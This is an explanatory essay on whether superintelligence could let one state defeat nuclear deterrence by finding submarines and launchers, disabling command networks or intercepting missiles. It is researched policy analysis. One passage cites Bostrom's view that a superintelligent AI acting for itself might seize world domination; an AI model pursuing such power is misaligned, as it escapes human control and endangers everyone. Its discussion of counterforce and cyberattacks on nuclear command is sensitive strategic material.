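# Decisive Strategic Advantage and Nuclear Deterrence: Would Superintelligence End Mutual Vulnerability?

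## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and why is it thought to threaten nuclear deterrence?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether the first project to build superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain such a lead. Nuclear weapons make a state very hard to dominate, because a state with a well-protected arsenal can devastate even a much stronger attacker. Some writers on AI, notably the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argue that superintelligence would remove this protection, but several scholars of international security doubt it.

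### How mutual vulnerability works

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an action by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, the expected loss comes from retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the central pillar of nuclear deterrence is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals each have that ability against the other, they live in mutual vulnerability, also called mutual assured destruction, and starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for either. President Kennedy said in his 1961 budget message that an aggressor had to know that enough American forces would "survive a first strike and penetrate his defenses in order to inflict unacceptable loss". The U.S. Naval Institute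 (1964) quoted the message as one of the most authoritative statements of American policy.

Deterrence therefore depends on how many warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets, and a state can own many warheads without having enough that would. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), writing, "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles, because ten such bombs could do terrible damage. Wohlstetter replied that the bombs were very unlikely to reach their targets. He estimated that even if the defender spread the bombers over ten sites and gave each a blast-resistant shelter, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

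States protect their weapons in four main ways. A silo, which is a hardened underground shaft, shields a missile from anything except a very close hit, but it cannot move. According to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, one incoming missile with several warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. Russia and the United States therefore keep many of their silo-based missiles ready for launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack and before any warhead has landed. Bombers are easy targets on the ground, so they also survive by leaving in time. Wohlstetter pointed out that American bombers in the mid-1950s flew about 31 hours a month, or four per cent of the time.

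Submarines and mobile launchers survive by hiding. A missile submarine can stay underwater for months, somewhere in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so its hunters must rely mostly on sound. The crew of a mobile launcher, a truck that carries and fires a nuclear missile, can park it in a tunnel, under a bridge or beneath netting, then move it again.

The nuclear powers mix these methods differently. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers but no mobile launchers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that this is because Americans would not have tolerated nuclear missiles on their roads. Russia uses all four methods. It has 327 land-based launchers, 198 of them mobile, along with 13 missile submarines and 60 bombers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Britain relies on submarines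 alone and keeps at least one of its four at sea at all times. France has submarines and aircraft, and India has both as well as land-based missiles. Pakistan and North Korea depend mainly on land-based weapons, which in Pakistan's case include aircraft. Israel is believed to have missiles and aircraft.

China's arsenal is changing fastest. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it has about 620 warheads, with more in production. It includes six missile submarines, three new silo fields and several kinds of mobile launcher, including about 28 DF-41 launchers according to a survey of Chinese missile brigades in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). China still stores most of its warheads apart from the missiles, which lowers the risk of an accidental launch but means it would have more to do before it could retaliate after a surprise attack. This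 helps explain why China is building an early-warning system and appears to be moving towards launch on warning.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a single AI project having technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In his account, whether any project gets that far ahead depends largely on the speed of the take-off, the passage from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and so makes rapid, self-reinforcing progress. If the take-off lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before another begins, but if it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

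Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, to see how far ahead leaders usually are. The runner-up finished between one and 60 months after the leader. Gaps of this size are longer than a fast take-off would take but shorter than a slow one.

In a take-off of middling speed, one project may or may not gain a decisive lead. Suppose the take-off lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader's AI takes nine months to reach what Bostrom called the crossover point, beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The rival reaches the crossover point only in month fifteen. Although the two take-offs overlap by half a year, the leader has a superintelligence three months before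 its rival's explosive growth begins.

Bostrom accepted that followers can narrow a lead by copying the leader, but he doubted that copying would always help them. A project that falls far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's methods, and the leader may prevent leaks or sabotage its competitors.

Bostrom then asked whether the winner would use its advantage to form a singleton, the term he had used in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or a dominant AI. The 2014 book lists reasons why people with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it this way: they dislike risking everything for more, they are unsure how a seizure of power would turn out, and the conspirators have to fear one another. Conquest by nuclear war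 would also do almost unthinkable harm. Bostrom thought that few of these concerns might restrain a superintelligent AI acting for itself, and that better technology would make conquest less destructive, whoever attempted it. His example was a nation that could disarm all others "at the press of a button", with no deaths and hardly any damage.

The disarming technology in that example is an assumption. Bostrom's case for a large lead rests on the dynamics of AI research and does not establish that such a lead would defeat submarines and mobile launchers. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, adds that the likely timing now favours the theory less. Much early thinking about fast take-offs assumed programs that could rewrite themselves without lengthy training. Today's language models do need lengthy training, and pimpale expects them to take months or years to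 become strongly superintelligent, with several projects improving at once. By Bostrom's own arithmetic, that pace makes a decisive lead less likely, though his middling case shows that one is still possible.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner applied the idea to military strategy in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay widely read in the technology industry and in government. He first argues that whoever controls superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

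Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage such progress can give. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner puts the dead at 292 for the coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq, and the tanks lost at 31 for the coalition and more than 3,000 for Iraq. He credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which consisted of fairly ordinary improvements such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

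If a century of progress takes less than a decade, each year of lead equals more than ten years at the old pace, and a lead of two or three years creates a gap at least as wide as the one in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner therefore holds that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. He expects robot factories to widen the gap as economic growth reaches tens of per cent a year and the leader builds billions of drones.

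He then extends the conclusion to nuclear weapons, and says that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He names several means:

- Better sensors and analysis could locate the quietest submarines, and mobile launchers too.
- Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into a rival's territory, find its nuclear forces, sabotage them and kill those in command.
- Improved sensors and targeting could strengthen missile defence, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.
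- Inventions that nobody can yet foresee might do the job some other way, for instance by switching off nuclear weapons from a distance.

If the intelligence explosion is rapid, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough for a decisive advantage. He suggests that the first superintelligences could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking before anyone had mass-produced new weapons, or that smaller drone swarms could threaten every enemy leader with instant death. He says only that his conclusion about nuclear deterrence "seems likely", and he concedes that unknown limits of science and many frictions could slow things down.

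The argument is weakest where it moves from Iraq to a nuclear power. The coalition could lose 31 tanks and 292 soldiers and still count the war a triumph, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and none of its surviving units could destroy an American city. Against a nuclear power, an attack that destroys nearly all of the enemy's forces may still end in catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists assigns 2,606 warheads to Russia's strategic forces, and an attack that eliminated 99 per cent of them would leave 26. The Gulf War is decent evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a battle between armies, but it offers no evidence on whether the same lead could eliminate all or nearly all of an enemy's warheads. For that part of his case, Aschenbrenner has to rely on the means he lists.

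### From a conventional lead to domination

Writers on both sides tend to conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that AI would give the leading state a large conventional military advantage, that it would eliminate a rival's second-strike capability, and that a state that had eliminated this capability would dominate.

A large lead in conventional arms and wealth is the easiest kind of advantage to believe in, and the kind the Gulf War comparison supports, but it leaves deterrence intact. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Before 1945 a state's safety depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemies', and so ultimately on its population and economy. Nuclear weapons changed this because their owner can destroy an enemy's cities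 without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. Before 1945 it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had an ally of the same rank. Today its arsenal, which Kristensen and Korda estimate at around 60 warheads, makes an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon infers that swarms of AI-directed drones would not make it safe to invade a state that could still destroy some of the invader's cities. If he is right, superintelligence could transform conventional war and still leave the nuclear powers unable to conquer one another.

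Whether a state could eliminate a rival's second-strike capability is a separate and mostly technical question. The answer depends on sensors, oceans, communications and interceptors, and on what the rival does in the meantime. Fearon thinks success is very unlikely. Lalwani and Winter-Levy are more open to the possibility, and they think the answer sets the stakes of the whole competition in AI, because even a state far ahead would have to temper its demands on nuclear-armed rivals if deterrence holds, but could threaten and coerce them as no state can now if it fails.

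Even then, domination would not follow automatically. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that whether and how such capabilities would translate into geopolitical dominance is a further question. Leaders would have to trust an untried capability, be willing to use it or threaten to, and turn a military result into lasting political control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it never made itself a world government. pimpale includes willingness in the definition, because a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive. On this version, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. This is less demanding than Bostrom's "complete world domination", since the actor need not govern anyone, but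 a rival with a working second strike could probably still prevent the actor from achieving it.

### Three routes to removing a second strike

Lalwani distinguishes three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy the weapons in a disarming first strike, which would require locating submarines and mobile launchers as well as silos. It could disable the command network, the people, computers and communications through which leaders order nuclear forces to fire, so that intact missiles never receive the order. Or it could intercept the missiles after launch.

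This division is older than the debate about AI. In 1958 Wohlstetter listed what any retaliatory force must do: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, make and communicate the decision to strike back, reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. Lalwani's routes correspond to failures of survival, communication and penetration, and most of Aschenbrenner's proposals fall under one of these. A few possibilities fit less neatly. Civil defence could reduce the damage from retaliation without stopping any warheads, and Bostrom imagined propaganda so effective that other nations would lay down their arms voluntarily, in which case their arsenals would still work but nobody would be willing to use them.

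An attacker could combine several methods. Interceptors that could never stop a full salvo might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike and that the target country could still launch through a damaged command network.

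## Could AI find and disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons?

A disarming first strike has to disable a rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos at nearly the same time, and an attack on the command network could support it. AI could help with each of these tasks, but some targets are much harder than others, and submarines are the hardest.

### Submarines

Most proposals for finding submarines combine weak clues. A submarine makes noise, its steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field, and its wake can disturb the surface enough for satellite radar to pick up. Laser light of certain colours can pass through the upper ocean and reflect off a hull. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that machine learning might combine such data from thousands of sensors and recognise faint signatures that human analysts would miss. Underwater drones could collect more data and help track whatever the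 sensors found.

Each method of detecting submarines has physical limits, and pimpale gives figures for several in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, can find even a silent submarine at perhaps 50 to 100 kilometres, but the pulse reveals the searching ship. A magnetic detector that China developed in 2017 has a range of about six kilometres. Magnetic signals fade with the cube of distance, so ten times the range would take a thousand times the sensitivity. Lasers reach about 200 metres down and do not work through cloud. Wakes are faint when a submarine travels slowly at depth, and neither lasers nor radar can find submarines under sea ice. pimpale concedes that no single method would be decisive, but thinks a state with a large enough lead in AI could combine them into a working surveillance system in two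 to four years.

Submarines have lost their concealment before. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, Soviet missiles had such short range that the submarines carrying them had to approach the United States, often through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy laid underwater microphones there and sent aircraft and attack submarines to locate each submarine they detected. Longer-range missiles later let Soviet submarines stay near home, but the Americans followed them with microphones towed behind ships and taps on undersea communication lines. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Winter-Levy adds that this advantage never gave the United States the ability to carry out a disarming strike. It also owed much to geography and to noisy Soviet submarines.

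In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Tom Stefanick (2025) forecasts that the missile submarines of the United States, Russia and China are likely to be reliable second-strike forces "over the next 20 years and beyond". Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Part of Stefanick's case is statistical. Suppose a group of hunters needs a time T to sweep an area once. A single sweep would find a stationary target, but a moving submarine may slip into water the hunters have already searched. In the simplest model, the chance of having found it by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), which is 63 per cent after one sweep, 95 per cent after three and 99 per cent after 4.6. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines searching three million square kilometres of Russian or Chinese home waters, each detecting everything within ten kilometres. If they searched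 at 10 kilometres an hour, one sweep would take about two months, and reaching a 95 per cent chance of finding any particular submarine would take about six months.

Real sensors would do worse, because they raise false alarms. Detection software makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. If it is too sensitive, false contacts swamp the operators, and tracking programs combine them into plausible tracks of submarines that do not exist. Making it less sensitive risks missing real submarines. A defender can cheaply worsen the problem with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

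Russian and Chinese submarines also patrol in protected home waters, called bastions, where aircraft, mines and seabed sensors endanger any vessel hunting them. Each side is therefore searching for the other. If in any given hour the hunter is four times as likely to be detected by a hidden sensor as to find the submarine, the defender will detect the hunter first 80 per cent of the time. A submarine crew that suspects it is being followed can also steer past friendly sensors to expose the follower.

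American submarines rely on the size of the open ocean instead. Stefanick calculates that trailing them with relays of underwater drones would take about 100,000 drones, spaced ten kilometres apart over ten million square kilometres, plus many more in transit or under repair. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build drones by the billion, so the number alone is not a strong objection to his argument. Noise is a bigger problem, because drones that signal to one another over ten kilometres would probably alert the submarine they were following.

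Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reaches much the same conclusion as Stefanick. Of the technologies he examined, only AI processing of passive sonar data improved detection, and the improvement was incremental. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looks ahead to the 2050s, warns instead that keeping submarines hidden may prove impossible.

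Stefanick's forecast assumes that the United States and its allies will improve their sensors roughly in parallel with China and Russia, so that each side can use new technology to protect its own submarines. pimpale replies that AI research could put one side many years ahead. The forecast is therefore good evidence about ordinary technological competition but weaker evidence about a world in which only one state has superintelligence, although magnetic signals would fade just as quickly in both cases.

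### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is easier to detect than a submarine because it is a large truck on land. Satellite radar works at night and through cloud, and even commercial satellites can now image moving trucks. States have plenty of pictures of launchers on parade to train recognition software. According to pimpale, radar satellites currently pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, and both the United States and China are working towards continuous coverage.

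The interval matters because an attacker has to strike everywhere the launcher could have gone since the last sighting. Half an hour after a sighting, a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour across open country could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. After three minutes, the circle is a hundred times smaller. Roads and terrain narrow the search further, but the truck can keep moving while the attacker's missile is in flight, so the attacker would need either very short flight times or a way to redirect warheads on their way down.

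Defenders can respond cheaply. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar much as the mesh in a microwave oven door blocks microwaves, and opaque cloth on top blocks cameras. Mountains cast radar shadows, jammers add noise, and decoy trucks add false targets. pimpale thinks that a defender could put such measures in place within months. More elaborate sensors might detect a launcher's exhaust gases leaking through the mesh, but the defender could then use sealed tunnels or electric engines. In a war, the defender could also shoot at the satellites.

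These defences would restrict the launchers' movements. If a defender confined its launchers to a few hundred miles of covered road instead of spreading them over a vast country, the force would be more like a fixed shelter network. An attacker could bombard the road without knowing which sections were occupied, though this would take many more warheads than striking only the occupied ones.

None of this helps launchers that have not left their bases. pimpale says that in peacetime Russia and China keep them in garrisons, and would send them out in a crisis. An attacker who struck by surprise could therefore treat them as fixed targets.

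### Silos and launch on warning

An attacker already knows where a rival's missile silos are, so the silos depend on thick concrete and on the possibility that their missiles will be launched before the attack arrives. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that concrete no longer offers much protection. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center brief based on their article, attributes the growing vulnerability of arsenals to leaps in weapons accuracy and a revolution in remote sensing.

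Accuracy matters so much because blast weakens quickly with distance. A warhead that lands half as far from a silo needs only about one-eighth of the explosive power to produce the same pressure on it. Accuracy also makes it easier to aim several warheads at one silo. In the past, a warhead that exploded nearby without destroying the silo could wreck the next one to arrive, an effect called fratricide. According to a review published by ISSF, Lieber and Press argue that modern warheads may fail in flight but will not miss, so the attacker can send a second or third in case others fail. If each warhead works 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, two will destroy the silo 99 per cent of the time and three will destroy it 99.9 per cent of the time.

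Smaller warheads can also explode high enough above the ground to avoid most fallout. Lieber and Press have written that some attacks of this kind would create "virtually no" fallout, and pimpale estimates that greater accuracy could reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. These advantages apply only to targets the attacker can locate.

The attacker must also hit the weapons before the rival can launch them. To launch on warning, a state has to detect the attack, inform its leaders, decide how to respond, transmit the order and fire the missiles, which then need time to fly clear. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile fired on a low trajectory from a submarine near the coast can hit targets 3,000 kilometres inland in about ten minutes, and coastal targets in under five. In a 2006 article that pimpale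 discusses, Lieber and Press estimated that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to absorb the warning and respond. Cyberattacks, jamming or a strike on the capital could delay them further.

For these reasons pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Bombers are on their airfields, mobile launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port, which leaves only a handful at sea to find. In the 2006 article, Lieber and Press counted 799 points that the United States would have to hit in Russia, and calculated that this would take 2,890 warheads. More accurate missiles might reduce that number.

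An attacker would find it hard to keep its preparations secret. In the 2006 scenario, the United States leaves some submarines at sea longer than usual and prepares its bombers without Russia noticing. But each additional submarine near the Russian coast raises the risk of discovery, and satellites can photograph airfields. The Soviet Union ran an intelligence programme, Operation RYAN, to look for signs of this kind of preparation. If a rival did notice, it could send its submarines to sea and its launchers onto the roads, and the attacker would have to search for them again. pimpale calls operational coordination by far the biggest uncertainty in this part of the plan.

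### Command networks

An attacker that could not find every weapon might instead try to block the order to launch them. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, according to Lalwani, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Some are easy targets, such as the large ground stations that transmit on the few radio frequencies that reach submarines. The United States has aircraft that can take over from these stations, but they transmit at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts for a ground station, and pimpale thinks an attacker could jam their signals. Buried cables to silos are harder to disrupt, especially if there are many.

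AI seems most likely to make a difference through cyberattack. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that states can defend against this by air-gapping their command networks more rigorously, so that they are physically separate from outside networks. States can also encrypt radio messages strongly, and combine encryption with random code tables printed on paper that only the sender and receiver hold. He writes that he would be surprised if such methods could not make the command links impenetrable, but this is an informed guess.

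Air-gapped software can still have flaws. pimpale argues that much of the software in command networks is old and almost certainly has many flaws, and people already use AI to find such flaws and write programs that exploit them. The Stuxnet virus spread to air-gapped computers, and AI might help an attacker identify disgruntled former employees of contractors to recruit. Defenders can also use AI to protect their networks, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that it is an open question which side will benefit more.

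Much modern encryption relies on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, and a superintelligence might find a shortcut. Paper code tables can avoid that weakness. If the key is truly random, at least as long as the message, and never reused, no amount of computing power can recover the message without it. An attacker would have to steal or copy the table to read the message, but could still block it by jamming the signal.

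Fearon also argues that disabling communications works only temporarily. The weapons' owner will try to restore contact, so the attacker must use the delay to destroy them or overthrow the government. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically, whereas pimpale says that it passes launch authority to officers in a bunker. On either account, cutting off Moscow would not guarantee that the missiles stayed unlaunched. A cyberattack is thus most useful in support of a physical attack, where a delay of even half an hour could matter a great deal.

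### The arithmetic of a complete strike

An attacker that is very likely to destroy any given weapon may still have poor odds of destroying all of them. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent for each submarine, it is about 90 per cent. Destroying all 198 of Russia's mobile launchers would be even harder if they had all dispersed.

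| Chance of destroying each target | All 10 submarines | All 198 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

The 95 per cent figure is already ambitious. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles have credited a proposed detection system with cutting the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, replied that this would take several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even if the system did cut survival to 5 per cent, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten submarines survived.

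Even one surviving submarine could do great damage. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, while a mobile launcher has one missile. The attacker might reduce the damage by sinking the submarine after its first launch revealed its position, or by intercepting some of its missiles.

The calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely because all ten might rely on the same satellites, software and intelligence. In the extreme case, where the attacks all succeed or all fail together, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance against each submarine would destroy all ten 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if the attacks were independent. But in the other 5 per cent of cases, all ten submarines would survive, with up to 2,000 warheads between them. The average number of survivors is half a submarine in both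 cases.

A weakness that affects the whole attack also limits what better weapons can achieve. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the defender has fooled the entire tracking system or learned of the attack in advance, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 95 per cent, however deadly each torpedo is.

### What computation and testing can establish

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that better AI would not make a disarming strike possible. Fearon summarises the central claim as being that sensor fusion, which combines many streams of imperfect data into one picture, is computationally intractable at the scale required, perhaps even for quantum computers. In a 2025 working paper, Geist and Alvin Moon discuss the limits that computational complexity and physics place on what even superintelligent machines could do.

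Tracking many objects is difficult because each new scan multiplies the number of ways to join contacts into tracks. Suppose a sensor reports ten unlabelled contacts, and a later scan reports ten more. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair the first set with the second. After five scans, there are about 10²⁶ ways to join the contacts into ten tracks, even without false alarms or missed detections. For problems of this type, no known method finds the best answer quickly in every case.

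That result concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, but an attacker needs only a sufficiently accurate estimate of where the weapons are. Complexity theory does not show that such an estimate is always infeasible. Delivery companies face a similarly rapid growth in possible routes, and they use methods that find good ones without checking them all. Tracking software likewise discards unlikely pairings early.

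Geist's argument is stronger once deception is considered. Unlike a delivery company's customers, a defender can use decoys and false signals to turn easy cases into hard ones. AI would help the defender make decoys more convincing and choose when to use them. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) likewise notes that the technologies that could expose mobile forces might also give states new ways to deceive an adversary. The standard for "good enough" is also high, because one missed submarine can carry 200 warheads.

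Faster computing also cannot make up for missing information. Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose its targets "even with unlimited computing resources", because the data no longer contain enough information to separate the targets from the noise. Fearon gives a simpler example, in which a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. No intelligence, however great, can predict the result without information that it does not have. More and better sensors can supply some of the missing information, so the obstacle is partly one of engineering and does not prove that submarines will stay hidden for ever.

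Fearon's main objection is that nobody could test a disarming strike. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right at once, in an operation no one has attempted. An air traffic system is also complex, but its operators can observe it every day and correct its faults. A superintelligent planner could run elaborate simulations of an attack, but they would rest on assumptions about the rival's forces, and the planner would have no real attacks to check them against.

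The objection applies more strongly to some parts of the plan than to others. A navy could follow submarines for years and check its estimates whenever one returned to port, so it might learn a good deal about how well its tracking worked. The attacker could also test missiles on ranges. But it could not safely test malware on a rival's real command network, because discovery might look like the start of an attack and would let the rival fix the flaw. It also could not rehearse the whole operation against an enemy who was trying to survive. Tests of individual parts mostly reveal failures that are independent of each other. Failures that affect many parts at once, such as when a decoy scheme has fooled every sensor for years, might not appear until the day of the strike.

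## Could missile defence and rapid progress outrun a rival's countermeasures?

A leader whose first strike missed one submarine or a few mobile launchers could still escape retaliation by shooting down the missiles they fired, perhaps a few dozen. The blogger Govind Pimpale (pimpale) therefore thinks missile defence is what makes the whole plan viable.

### What interceptors can do today

An interceptor can hit a ballistic missile in any of three phases of flight. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the rocket burns brightly and has not yet released its warheads, but the interceptor must already be nearby. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for about 20 minutes. A single battery on the ground can cover a huge area during this phase, but light decoys follow the same path as the warheads and are hard to tell apart. In the terminal phase, the warheads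 re-enter the atmosphere and air resistance exposes the decoys, but less than 30 seconds remain and each battery can protect only a small area.

The United States relies on midcourse interception, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, which may be generous. Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that the country has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over seven decades without showing that any system can stop even one missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack. They do not expect the current system to defend reliably against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures in the next 15 years. A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, and some may carry 200.

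Firing several interceptors at each warhead raises the chance of stopping it. If each shot has an independent 55 per cent chance of success, the probability that four shots all miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent. Defending against 200 warheads this way would use 800 interceptors and let about eight warheads through.

| Shots at each of 200 warheads | Interceptors used | Average number of warheads getting through | Chance that none gets through |
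|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 90 | almost zero |
| 4 | 800 | 8 | 0.02% |
| 7 | 1,400 | 0.7 | 47% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.07 | 93% |

Better accuracy would save a lot of interceptors. If each shot had a 90 per cent chance of hitting, firing three at each warhead in a 200-warhead attack would use 600 interceptors and let through, on average, one warhead in every five attacks. But extra shots do not help against a failure that affects them all, such as a decoy that fools the sensors guiding every interceptor.

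### Would AI make defence cheaper than attack?

Strategists compare the expense of attack and defence using the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends on weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the example of a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop. The defender must spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends, so the rival can win by building more missiles. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would fall to 10 cents per dollar, and building more missiles would become a losing strategy.

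The example's prices are only illustrative, but cutting the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction, much more than Pimpale forecasts. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. At equal prices, a leader with a much bigger budget could still outspend its rival, but it would have no advantage per dollar spent.

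Even the tenfold cut goes well beyond what Pimpale's evidence supports. He looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and overheads such as finance, legal work and business development make up another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent covers materials, components and the work of building and launching rockets. Pimpale does not calculate what these shares imply, but if AI did all the research and overhead work for free, the companies' costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require the remaining costs to fall three- to fivefold.

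Some bought-in components might also become cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference is research and testing, which AI could make cheaper for suppliers as well. If all of the remaining cost went to suppliers with similar cost breakdowns, and AI also did their research and overhead work for free, the total cost would fall by a factor of roughly four to ten. This is optimistic, because some of the money pays for welding, assembly and raw materials. But Pimpale expects larger savings on military products, whose prices include more paperwork and the wages of staff with security clearances.

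Mass production would reduce costs further, with or without AI. It would also spread the cost of research over so many units that automating the research would save little on each one.

### Interceptors in orbit

Hitting missiles in the boost phase avoids the decoy problem, but the leader would need interceptors in orbit so that some were always close to any possible launch site. The United States worked on such a system, Brilliant Pebbles, in the late 1980s and cancelled it in 1993. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes it as more or less the same idea as the space-based part of Golden Dome, the national missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025. Defence companies are competing to build the new constellation, which does not exist yet (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

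Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which he thinks could stop ten missiles launched from one place. He guesses that with AI's help each would cost $100,000 to build and another $100,000 to launch, for a total of $20 billion. By comparison, the United States spends over $800 billion a year on defence.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for the US Congress, puts the price far higher. Its *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system like the one Trump ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for about 60 per cent of this. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the system would use 7,800 satellites, also able to engage ten missiles at once. The satellites would cost an average of $22 million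 each, 110 times Pimpale's figure. Launch makes up less than 5 per cent of the cost, so cheaper rockets would barely reduce it.

Much of the disagreement is about the starting price. Pimpale starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, equal to $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money, and assumes that mass production and AI would cut this roughly tenfold. The same cut would bring CBO's price down to $2.2 million per satellite, or $220 billion for 100,000 of them. Satellites in such low orbits last only about five years because the thin air slows them down, so a fifth would need replacing each year, at a cost of another $44 billion. The United States could probably afford this, but it would be one of the largest items in its defence budget.

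General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, rejects the high cost estimates. He told lawmakers that outside groups simply take the cost of an older system and multiply it, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But he has also said that boost-phase interceptors in orbit will not go into production if they are unaffordable (Defense One, 2026).

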